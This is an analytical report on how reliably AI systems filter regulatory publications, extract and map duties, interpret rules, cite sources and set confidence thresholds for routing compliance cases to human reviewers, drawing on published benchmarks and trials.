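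On 423 pairs of duties and policies from one institution, the system had an F1 of 0.877. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.842 when it could search the same regulations. Removing the recorded links between provisions lowered the system's F1 the most, to 0.831.

The AI missed 17 of the 85 cases where a policy omitted a duty altogether, most often because the regulation implied the duty without stating it. Other cases required following three or more cross-references, or knowing how one country had applied the rule.

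The team lowered the threshold for live use and reports that this raised recall and lowered precision. The reported figures can't all be right if each pair gets one label, because the recall figures imply that the system labelled about 93% of the pairs correctly, while the precision figures imply at most 88%. The four-month trial is better evidence.

In the trial, the system found 1,127 confirmed gaps and missed 47 that analysts found, a recall of 96.0%. Of the missed gaps, 23 were in chains of amendments to the bank capital standards, and 14 were in duties that the EU investment rules only imply. Three of the 47 were critical. The system found 24 confirmed gaps that analysts had not yet flagged. If those are among the 1,127, analysts had found 1,150 of the 1,174 known gaps, or 98%, slightly more than the system.

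The project also produced one figure for a task close to control mapping. To fit the results into the institution's 847 compliance categories, the team built a layer with "94.1% automated classification accuracy" and sent the ambiguous 5.9% to people. Because the two numbers add up to 100%, the first may be the share the software handled rather than the share it got right.

Other studies test how well models check a document against a fixed list of requirements. *ReCon* (2026) tested whether eight small models could tell from a policy if an organisation met each of 93 controls in an international security standard. The best had a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing would score 50%, and four of the eight were below 60%. The results of *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) are more encouraging. Every language model beat an older tool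 called AutoCompliance at checking ten privacy policies against the GDPR's disclosure duties. Neither study tested whether a model could find the right control in a company's own catalogue, where the control may have an unhelpful name or no written description.

### A year of 10,000 publications

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 publications in a year, 400 of them relevant. Its filter has 95% recall and rejects 95% of the irrelevant ones.

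| | Flagged | Set aside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Irrelevant | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 860 | 9,140 | 10,000 |

With the filter, analysts open 860 documents instead of 10,000. Only 380 of those 860 are relevant, a precision of 44%, which surprises people who have bought a "95% accurate" product. Irrelevant publications outnumber relevant ones by 24 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

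Overall accuracy is no use for judging a filter. The seller's claim would be true, since the filter gets 9,500 of the 10,000 publications right, or 95%. But a filter that rejected every publication would get 9,600 right.

An analyst who read a random 100 of the 9,140 set-aside documents would probably find none of the 20 missed ones, so a clean result from such a small check is little evidence that none were missed.

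Precision also changes with the mix of documents. If only 200 of the 10,000 publications were relevant, the same filter would find 190 and raise 490 false alarms, and precision would drop to 28%. The EURO-5K scores also depend on the mix, because a third of the sentences in that collection are duties. If only one sentence in ten were a duty and the error rates stayed the same, the fine-tuned Llama model's precision would fall from 87% to about 59%. The real drop might be smaller, because the collection includes sentences chosen to look like duties, and ordinary legal text probably has fewer sentences like these.

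### Errors along the chain

A duty has to survive every step to reach the right control. Suppose that the firm's feeds deliver 98% of what they should, the filter has 95% recall, extraction captures 88% of duties, and mapping links 90% of those correctly. The 88% is close to what several models achieved on the outside financial duties, and the other rates are assumptions. Out of 1,000 duties that apply to the firm:

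| Step | Success rate | Duties lost | Duties left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feeds deliver the document | 98% | 20 | 980 |
| The filter marks it as relevant | 95% | 49 | 931 |
| Extraction records the duty | 88% | 112 | 819 |
| Mapping links it to the right controls | 90% | 82 | 737 |

Each step looks reasonably accurate on its own, but together they handle only about 74% of the duties correctly. An analyst who reviewed the finished mappings and corrected every mistake would raise this to 82%. Earlier steps dropped the other 181 duties, so the analyst would never see them.

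The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an awkwardly worded duty may cause trouble at several steps. The share of duties that get through every step could be anywhere from 71%, if no two errors fell on the same duty, to 88%, the rate at the weakest step, if the errors overlapped as much as possible. The calculation also treats every document as containing the same number of duties, though a single missed document could contain fifty.

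Guo and colleagues measured this effect across two steps. The gap-finding step's F1 fell from 0.877 to 0.834 when it used the system's own extracted duties instead of the experts' versions. Recall for the whole chain was 96.0%, well above 74%, but that figure excludes anything that both the system and the analysts missed.

### Building a test set

A firm can measure its error rates only by testing the software on the regulatory publications it receives. The test documents should come from everything that arrived over a period, including what analysts or software filed as irrelevant. Past compliance tasks are easier to collect, but they cover only the rules the firm noticed. Adding known misses from audits and examinations helps, but they should be scored separately because they are harder than average.

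Two people then label each document without seeing the software's answer, with a third to settle disagreements, and record the reason for each decision.

The uncertainty in a recall estimate depends more on the number of relevant documents in the sample than on the sample's total size. At the rate in the example above, a random sample of 2,500 publications would include about 100 relevant ones. If the software found 95 of them, its true recall could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If it found 95% of 400 relevant documents, the range would narrow to between 92% and 97%. At three minutes per document, two people each labeling the whole smaller sample would need 250 hours in total. A firm that can't spare that time should at least know how uncertain its recall figure is.

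An overall score can hide weaker performance on some documents. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the F1 score for resolving cross-references was 0.90 on American securities rules but 0.81 on the bank capital standards, so the team sent all documents on those standards to an analyst. A firm that reports results separately for each regulator and document type can do the same.

The vendor also must not see the test documents. If someone adjusts the instructions or the relevance profile after seeing the answers, the next score will be too high. Koniaris and colleagues divided their collection by legal act, so that sentences from one act could not appear in both the training and test data. A firm might reserve documents from its most recent months for testing, which would also show how well the software handles new rules. Examples for improving the software should come from a separate set.

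Published scores are useful for ruling out weak products, but each score depends on the firm where the system was tested and on the test collection's mix of documents and definition of a duty. When Guo and colleagues tried their system at a second bank, F1 fell from 0.877 to 0.841, and training on 50 of that bank's examples raised it to 0.863. The second test had only 87 pairs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

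*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues that financial firms should validate the whole application, including its data, search and controls, and revalidate it after any material change. For a regulatory filter, that means running the test documents through the feeds and settings the firm will use, and repeating the test when the vendor replaces the model or the firm enters a new line of business.

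A new drafting style can have the same effect as a new product. During the trial by Guo and colleagues, the system's confidence scores dropped when an amendment to the bank capital standards nested conditions inside other conditions. The team noticed within six hours and retrained the system within two days. Retraining can make a system worse at documents it used to handle well, so a firm should rerun the whole test set before relying on the retrained system.

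## How reliable AI is at saying what a rule requires

Sellers who call classification reliable usually add that interpretation is not. Interpretation takes three separate abilities: stating what a text says, choosing between defensible readings of it, and applying it to a firm's facts. DORA's definition of a microenterprise, with its ambiguous "and/or", requires all three. A model might quote the definition correctly but rely on an unstated assumption that only one of the financial figures has to be within the limit. Or it might choose a sound reading and still give a crowdfunding platform with six employees the wrong answer, because its input left out five full-time contractors who could take the platform over the staff limit.

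### Stating what a text says

The most relevant recent test is in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026). It has 110 questions about the EU's AI Act, each with a list of up to five points that a correct answer must contain. For example, an answer on how the Act defines "risk" must mention the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. A language model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers against these points. A human reviewer checked 50 of its grading decisions and agreed with all of them.

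Five developers entered assistants built for regulatory work, without seeing the questions in advance. For comparison, Virgolin and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in spring 2026, and an older model with built-in web search.

| System | Points covered | Questions with every point covered | Right article cited | Right paragraph cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 95.1% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 95.7% |
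| GPT-5.5 with excerpts from the Act | 95.4% | 89.4% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 95.4% | 89.1% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 94.4% | 89.1% | 99.1% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 89.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 88.7% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 67.7% |
| Older model with web search (early 2025) | 83.8% | 70.9% | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous university lab | 71.5% | 62.7% | 87.5% | 66.0% |

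GPT-5.5 answered about 89% of the questions completely, and only two of the five specialised assistants did as well. The best models for extracting reporting duties found about 92% of them. The tasks are too different to say which one software does better, but these results don't suggest that it is reliable at extracting duties but not at explaining them.

Answers to questions that the researchers had rated hard were incomplete 31% of the time, about twice as often as answers to the other questions. The hard questions had more points to cover, and the AI missed about 13% of the points on both easy and hard questions. A question with many parts is therefore more likely to get an incomplete answer, which is a reason to ask about one duty at a time.

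Some of the failures were due to a flawed answer key. The question that systems failed most often, in 45 of 48 gradings, asked whether an AI system is itself high-risk if it only structures or deduplicates information for a use on the Act's high-risk list. The correct answer in the key was a clear no, so "not necessarily" counted as wrong. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may reflect the annotator's preference. "Not necessarily" is the better answer, because Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform such narrow tasks unless they profile people.

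Other failures were real, including one by Pharos Labs' assistant, which had the best overall score in the challenge. The question described a contractor that fine-tunes a licensed AI system and uses it under its own brand to run a region's gas supply. The contractor has duties as both the system's provider and its user, but the assistant left out the user's duties.

No lawyers took this test. The best-known comparison with lawyers is older and covers American legal research. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, gave the same 200 questions to practising lawyers and four products, including ChatGPT. Large American law firms helped write the questions, and graders scored the answers for accuracy, sources and clarity. On average, the AI products scored higher than the lawyers on 150 questions, and their lead on those questions averaged 31 percentage points.

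The lawyers did better on questions that required deeper nuance, according to Scott, who covered the results for Legal Cheek. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes the lawyers' work as traditional manual research, so they worked without AI. The tests took place in July 2025, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the leading vendors were absent, so current products may do better. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison between current models and compliance officers.

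### Invented and unsupported citations

An analyst can check an answer quickly only if it cites the right passage. Models have a poor record of doing this, though much of the evidence concerns court cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33% of queries, either making a false statement or giving a citation that didn't support the answer. The tools tested were from 2024, so these figures are out of date.

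In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tracked invented case citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. They had each model draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match. The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

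If 6.57% of citations are invented and the errors are independent, a document with ten citations has about a 50% chance of containing at least one invented case. Checking has also become harder because newer models cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and those cases are less famous, so a lawyer is less likely to spot a fake. The series ends before the current models, which could be better or worse.

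A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one, because a search will find it. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 933 involve a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. More than half of the 2,203 date from 2026. These counts show how common the problem has become in court, but they don't measure how often models make the mistake, since more people now use them.

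Models seem to cite legislation more accurately than case law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), models hallucinated 66.9% of their mentions of precedents, compared with 14.8% of their mentions of laws. Supplying the text of the law lowered the hallucination rate. With regulations, the more common problem may be citing the right article but the wrong paragraph. In the AI Act test, GPT-5.5 with web search found 99.1% of the expected articles, but only 89.7% of the expected references when the paragraph also had to match. Such an error matters in a text like DORA, where one point of Article 9(4) covers network structure and the next covers access rights.

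Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could check citations, using 1,300 excerpts, many with planted errors. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 0.55 implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It caught 83.2% of the citations that misdescribed a case, but only 52.8% of those with the wrong page number. Some of its failures occurred because it lacked access to legal databases.

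Compliance teams have an easier job checking citations, since the official texts of most regulations are free online. A simple program can confirm that a cited paragraph exists and contains the quoted words. The analyst then has to judge whether the paragraph supports the answer.

### Choosing between defensible readings

Legal terms have open texture, so some questions have more than one defensible answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) encountered this problem when they compared models with judges. They repeated an experiment in which 61 US federal judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages after a car crash. The injured passenger's damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap.

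Four of the eight versions placed the case in a Wyoming court, which must apply the law of the state where the crash happened. The other four placed it in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment treated that as the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also gave it every time. The judges gave it 52% of the time. But part of that gap comes from the answer key. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer. One judge argued for applying Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there.

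Wyoming's rule is a fairer test because it leaves little room for argument. Averaging the published results for the different versions shows that judges followed the law about 77% of the time in Wyoming and 45% in South Dakota. These figures are rough because each version had fewer than eight judges on average, but the models did better than the judges even where the law was clear.

The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that many thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation. GPT-5 showed no such reluctance. *Judge AI* (2026), their earlier paper using a war crimes case, also found that precedent influenced nearly all the models tested much more than sympathy did. Compliance teams will mostly welcome this adherence to legal rules, but it may make a model a poor guide to how a supervisor will treat a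 hard case, if supervisors depart from the formal reading as these judges did.

A model can also give the right answer only because it always gives the same kind of answer. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, always chose the state where both people lived, so it scored 100% in South Dakota and 0% in Wyoming.

Even a sensible reading of a rule causes trouble if the user can't see that the model chose it over another. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. The model said yes without qualification, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Demir found that models also tend to pick an option when none of those offered is right. A firm facing two defensible readings needs to know about both, since it may prefer the stricter one. Recent systems do sometimes leave a question open, as the "not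 necessarily" answers in the AI Act test show. Firms can encourage this by instructing the model to list each defensible reading and the words that support it.

### Rewording the question

An analyst can't rely on a reading that changes when the question is reworded. The largest experiment on this, *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 older models on 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a damaged GPS device counts as a car "accessory". The researchers worded each question in nine ways, for instance by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", or by asking whether the customer was *not* covered. A model gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

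This result makes the models look worse than they were. Some wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that John is not covered. The researchers also took the first word or part of a word as the answer, so the models couldn't reason before answering. GPT-4, the strongest model in the group, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

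Models of that period could give inconsistent answers even when the question wasn't reworded. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the same question several times, and the models sometimes changed their answers about which side should win.

Newer models seem much more consistent. When Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was part of an experiment and should consider sympathy directly, it still gave the expected answer every time. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5 and four other recent models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios. That sample was small, and the questions were moral rather than legal.

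Smaller models remain less stable. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 30 human rights cases each, and rewording the question changed 14 to 23% of the verdicts. A firm that runs a small model on its own servers for confidentiality should check whether rewording a question changes the model's answer.

Virgolin and colleagues tested a different kind of pressure by putting each question at the end of a long conversation and then telling the system that its answer might contain hallucinations. When GPT-5.5 had excerpts from the Act, it still answered 89.1% of the questions completely, almost the same as before. When it used web search, its share of complete answers fell from 89.1% to 84.8%. The older search model improved from 70.9% to 76.7%, apparently because the challenge led it to fix poor answers.

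Stability is only useful if the model also responds to changes that matter. One Llama model in the insurance experiment answered "not covered" to all 138 disputes in their basic wording, so its consistency was not useful. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) therefore tests both kinds of change, since a legally relevant change may properly alter the answer but a harmless rewording should not. A compliance team can do the same with a few settled questions by asking each one in several wordings, then changing "90 days" to "30 days" in the rule and checking whether the answer changes.

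### Judging whether a firm complies

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply a rule to facts by comparing their judgments of compliance with the AI Act to those of legal experts. Because real compliance files are rarely public, it uses fictional ones written by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

First, the model invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and managing a gas supply. Given one article of the Act at a time, it then planned subtle ways each system might violate it. The five articles cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, the model wrote an excerpt of technical documentation that gave the facts but not whether the system complied. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

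Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers who specialise in regulation scored the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt and rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how believable the documents were, and the median score was 4 out of 5.

The experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works for rating scales. Two of the six experts account for much of the disagreement, because one was consistently strict and the other lenient. Agreement would be 0.786 without those two, but the researchers kept their scores. The experts disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which one expert scored 1 and two scored 5.

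Ten models then did the same task, and the researchers compared their scores with the median of the three experts. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Same score as the median expert | F1 on the yes-or-no question | Scored higher | Scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 0.911 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4 | 58.3% | 0.860 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 0.903 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
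| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0.846 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 44.2% | 0.736 | 54.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7% | 0.913 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 38.3% | 0.903 | 20.8% | 40.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median expert's score only 60% of the time but had an F1 of about 0.9, because F1 is calculated after scores of 4 and 5 are grouped as "compliant" and scores of 1 to 3 as "not compliant". A 5 from the expert and a 4 from the model therefore count as agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median expert on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the median expert's exact score in only 41.7% of cases, yet it had the highest F1. For comparison, a model that called every excerpt compliant would have an F1 of about 0.6.

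The F1 score measures how well a model identifies compliant systems, but a compliance team mostly worries about violations. If a model rates a bank's access controls too low, an analyst spends an afternoon confirming that they work. If it rates them too high, the bank may leave them unchanged, and an employee who moved from trading to payments keeps her old permissions. Rating a 2 as a 4 can hide a violation, although rating a 4 as a 5 does no harm.

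GPT-4o matched the experts' exact scores more often than o3 did, but it overrated compliance in twice as many excerpts, so a firm that fears missed violations might prefer o3. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair", it overrated compliance by an average of 0.13 points instead of 0.46, but the average size of its errors grew from 0.56 to 0.64 points.

On these documents, the best model also predicted the expert panel's view about as well as one of the panel's own members. For a sample of 60 excerpts, the researchers checked whether a model's score or one expert's score was closer to the other experts' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as the expert 91% of the time. It passed the researchers' test for standing in for any of the three experts, and GPT-5 passed for two of them.

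Real files would be harder to judge than the AIReg-Bench excerpts. The researchers told GPT-4.1-mini not to base violations on lies or missing details in the documentation, so each excerpt was meant to contain the facts needed to judge it. A real firm's file may be incomplete or flattering. Compliance professionals the researchers interviewed described assessments as a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators, but the models had to judge a single document. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and no AIReg-Bench scores for the current ones seem to be public.

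### What a better model would fix

One way to tell whether an error comes from the model or from missing or faulty information is to give the same model better information and see whether the error disappears. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing, correcting or completing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% when it had both texts, so most of its errors from memory came from not having the texts.

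Less dramatic results also suggest that models do better with more context. GPT-4o's agreement with the AIReg-Bench experts, measured by a weighted kappa, fell from 0.775 to 0.654 when it wasn't given the text of the relevant article. In *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026), most models wrote more complete data protection assessments when their instructions included more context.

Incorrect information reduced accuracy more than missing information. When Molfetta and colleagues altered dates, exceptions and other details in the supplied acts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell to 14%, far below its accuracy from memory. Altering a fifth of the passages cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 88.4% to 35.7%. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that looked misleading. A lawyer with only the altered texts might also have been misled, but could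 have looked up the originals.

A model can misstate a rule if its regulatory feed supplies an old version, even when nobody has tampered with the feed. The AI Act questions by Virgolin and colleagues reflect the law as of 1 May 2026. On 27 July, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus added new deadlines and prohibitions, so a system could answer some of those questions correctly under the May version and still misinform a firm today.

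| Cause of the error | Would a better model fix it? |
|---|---|
| The model overlooks an exception or one of several duties | Largely |
| The answer depends on how the analyst words the question | Largely, and newer models already seem steadier |
| The model invents a citation | Partly; checking against the official text catches these sooner |
| The rule refers to another text that the model doesn't have | Only if the model can find and open that text |
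| The feed supplies an outdated version | Only if the model can check the official source |
| The authority hasn't issued its guidance or standards yet | No |
| Nobody has recorded a fact about the firm | No, though the model could ask for it |
| The text supports two readings | No; it could set out both, but the firm has to choose |

Missing guidance affects people as much as models. When Marino and colleagues ran their tests, courts had not yet interpreted the AI Act and the technical standards meant to explain its requirements were unfinished, which probably contributed to the experts' disagreement. Once the standards are finished, a firm should add them to the material its model reads and reopen the decisions it made without them.

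Facts about the firm are the hardest gap to close, because there may be no document to give the model. In the appraisal case that Burns described, a perfect reading of the amended lending rule would not have revealed that the bank sent its appraisals by email. Software connected to the bank's mail system might find that out, but only if the model looked for it. To test for this problem, a firm can take a past case, remove the deciding fact, and check whether the model requests it or answers without it.

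## Setting the confidence threshold for sending a case to a person

A model that lacks the deciding fact may answer anyway, with a high confidence score. This matters because many systems, including SureCloud's, use the score to decide when, or whether, an analyst sees a case. A round threshold like 0.9 may be a poor choice, because the same score can mean different things in different systems and reviews cost money.

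### Where scores come from

A classifier trained on labelled examples, like the BERT models that find reporting duties, assigns a probability to each possible label. For a sentence in DORA, it might give 0.93 for "duty" and 0.07 for "not a duty", and the software uses the higher number as the confidence score. These probabilities can be accurate for text that resembles the training examples but misleading for other text.

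A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates how likely each token is to follow the text before it. Software can combine these probabilities into a confidence score, but sellers of the largest models often don't make them available. The score depends on the text before the answer as well as the answer itself. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

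Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the quality of the estimates varies widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The study used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103 and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

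*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence much less useful, with an average 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. It tested models including Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google.

Finally, software can send the same question to one model many times, or to several models once each, and use the share of matching answers as the confidence score. This needs no access to a model's internal calculations, but every extra answer costs money, and matching answers can still be wrong.

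A buyer should ask which kind of confidence score a product displays. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's token probabilities can be accurate when its stated confidence isn't, or the reverse.

### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, answers with a score of 0.6 are right 60% of the time, and so on. To check this, a firm needs cases for which it knows the right answer. Suppose that experts have checked 1,000 mappings between duties and controls:

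| Score | Mappings | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 600 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 250 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Below 0.80 | 150 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

ECE = 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.06 = 0.025

The scores are therefore about 2.5 percentage points off on average, though the exact figure depends on how the firm divides the bands. The average can also hide a problem at the top of the scale, where small gaps matter most. The gap of 0.01 in the first row means that 2% of those mappings are wrong, twice the 1% that the scores imply.

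A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful score either. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) had language models sort IT help desk requests into eight categories. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was given a few examples and assigned every ticket a confidence of 1.000, although it was right on only 45.9%. Gupta then used 500 labelled tickets to correct the scores, which changed every 1.000 to 0.480. This reduced the ECE from 0.541 to 0.021, but every ticket still had the same score, so no threshold could separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

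A firm therefore also needs to know whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. GPT-4o-mini's identical scores gave 0.5, which is no better than chance.

### Deriving the threshold

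Once the scores are calibrated, the threshold follows from the costs. Let p be the confidence in a mapping, c the cost of a review, C the cost of an error that nobody corrects, and r the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects (the catch rate).

If the firm accepts the mapping without review, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If an analyst reviews it, the firm pays for the review and still bears the cost of any error the analyst misses, for a total of c + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × C. Review is cheaper when

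(1 − p) × r × C > c

which is the same as p < 1 − c / (r × C).

Suppose a review costs €60 and an uncorrected error costs €3,000. The threshold is 1 − 60/3,000, or 0.98, if the reviewer catches every error, and falls to 1 − 60/1,950, or about 0.97, if the reviewer catches 65% of them.

A less reliable reviewer should see fewer cases, because each €60 review is less likely to catch an error. A firm that raises its analysts' catch rate should therefore send them more cases, and it has to measure that rate rather than assume it.

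The formula also assumes that analysts never change a correct mapping to a wrong one. If they do this to 1% of correct mappings, each review adds almost €30 in expected error costs, and the threshold drops to about 0.95.

The version for a perfect reviewer is known as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied in 1970 when an automatic classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates it with a case where declining is a fifth as bad as making an error. The classifier should then answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.8, and whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. But Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out.

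When a wrong routing costs five times as much as having a person sort the ticket, the formula gives a threshold of 0.80. But when Gupta tried several thresholds on labelled tickets, using a simple classifier based on word counts, 0.60 worked best because the classifier's scores were too low. The published figures imply that it correctly routed about 85% of the tickets it scored between 0.60 and 0.70.

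With a confidence threshold of 0.60, the classifier routed 70.5% of new tickets by itself, and the share of all tickets sent to the wrong place fell from 15.3% to 3.5%. Total cost was 38% lower than with no human sorting. A threshold of 0.80 without corrected scores would have reduced the cost by only 27%.

The language models did much worse. With corrected scores and a threshold of 0.80, seven of the eight set-ups sent every ticket to a person, and the other routed only 19 of 1,000 tickets automatically. The comparison favoured the simple classifier, which was trained on 33,486 labelled tickets, while the language models were small or older ones that were given at most 24 examples and no definitions of the categories. Still, a firm that writes a short prompt and trusts the resulting scores is using a language model in much the same way.

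### A threshold for each kind of decision

A single threshold for a whole workflow would be right only if every decision had the same costs and catch rate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a form that lets the cost of declining to answer vary from case to case, and the cost of an error can vary in the same way. With invented but plausible figures, three decisions might look like this:

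| Decision | Cost of a review | Cost of an error | Catch rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which team gets the task? | €10 | €50 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Which controls does the duty affect? | €60 | €3,000 | 65% | 0.97 |
| Does an exemption apply? (answer: yes) | €300 | €200,000 | 80% | 0.998 |

A threshold of 0.97 for all three would send analysts many routing decisions that aren't worth checking, while accepting exemptions that could be wrong 3% of the time.

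The threshold can also depend on the answer. A wrong "no" on an exemption might waste only €5,000 of work, so with the same review cost and catch rate, the threshold for a "no" would be about 0.93.

These thresholds are only as reliable as the cost estimates behind them. Firms rarely know the cost of an error precisely, but they can check how much the threshold changes when they vary the estimate. When Gupta varied the cost of a wrong routing from two to twenty times the cost of human sorting, the best threshold for the simple classifier rose from 0.39 to 0.79.

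### When none of the options is right

A confidence threshold may not catch missed gaps in control mapping. When no existing control covers a duty, the software should report a gap. If it links the duty to the most similar control instead, the gap does not appear on the list.

Demir tested this kind of error in October 2026 with citations of US court cases. Each of the 5,314 test items was a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, but what the earlier case decided (its holding) was removed. The model had to pick the missing holding from five candidates or choose "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct.

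The six generative models, which write their answers as text, still picked a holding in many of the items that didn't contain the right one, from 38% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini. The models seldom made the opposite mistake, choosing "none" in fewer than 8% of the items that did contain the right holding.

Demir also tested four decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each option instead of text. The first of them, Jev, came out in September 2026. Jev wrongly picked a holding in only 30% of the items that had no correct one, but it also wrongly chose "none" in 26% of the items that did. A decision model gives a firm more control than a plain answer would, because the firm can set its own threshold on the probability of "none".

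In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, still chose a holding 60% of the time when the right one was missing, and its average stated confidence in these wrong answers was 0.91. Its expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items. Treating answers with a stated confidence below 0.90 as "none" cut the wrong picks considerably, but finding a suitable threshold requires labelled cases.

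Requiring two models to agree also reduced wrong citations. Gemini alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity chose the same one, wrong citations fell to 9.4%. But unnecessary reviews, in which an item went to a person even though the right holding was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

The full workload would exceed 12.7%, because a person must also review items the system correctly flags as having no right holding. These made up about 31% of the test, so the published figures imply that at least a third of all items would go to a person. Real work should contain fewer such cases.

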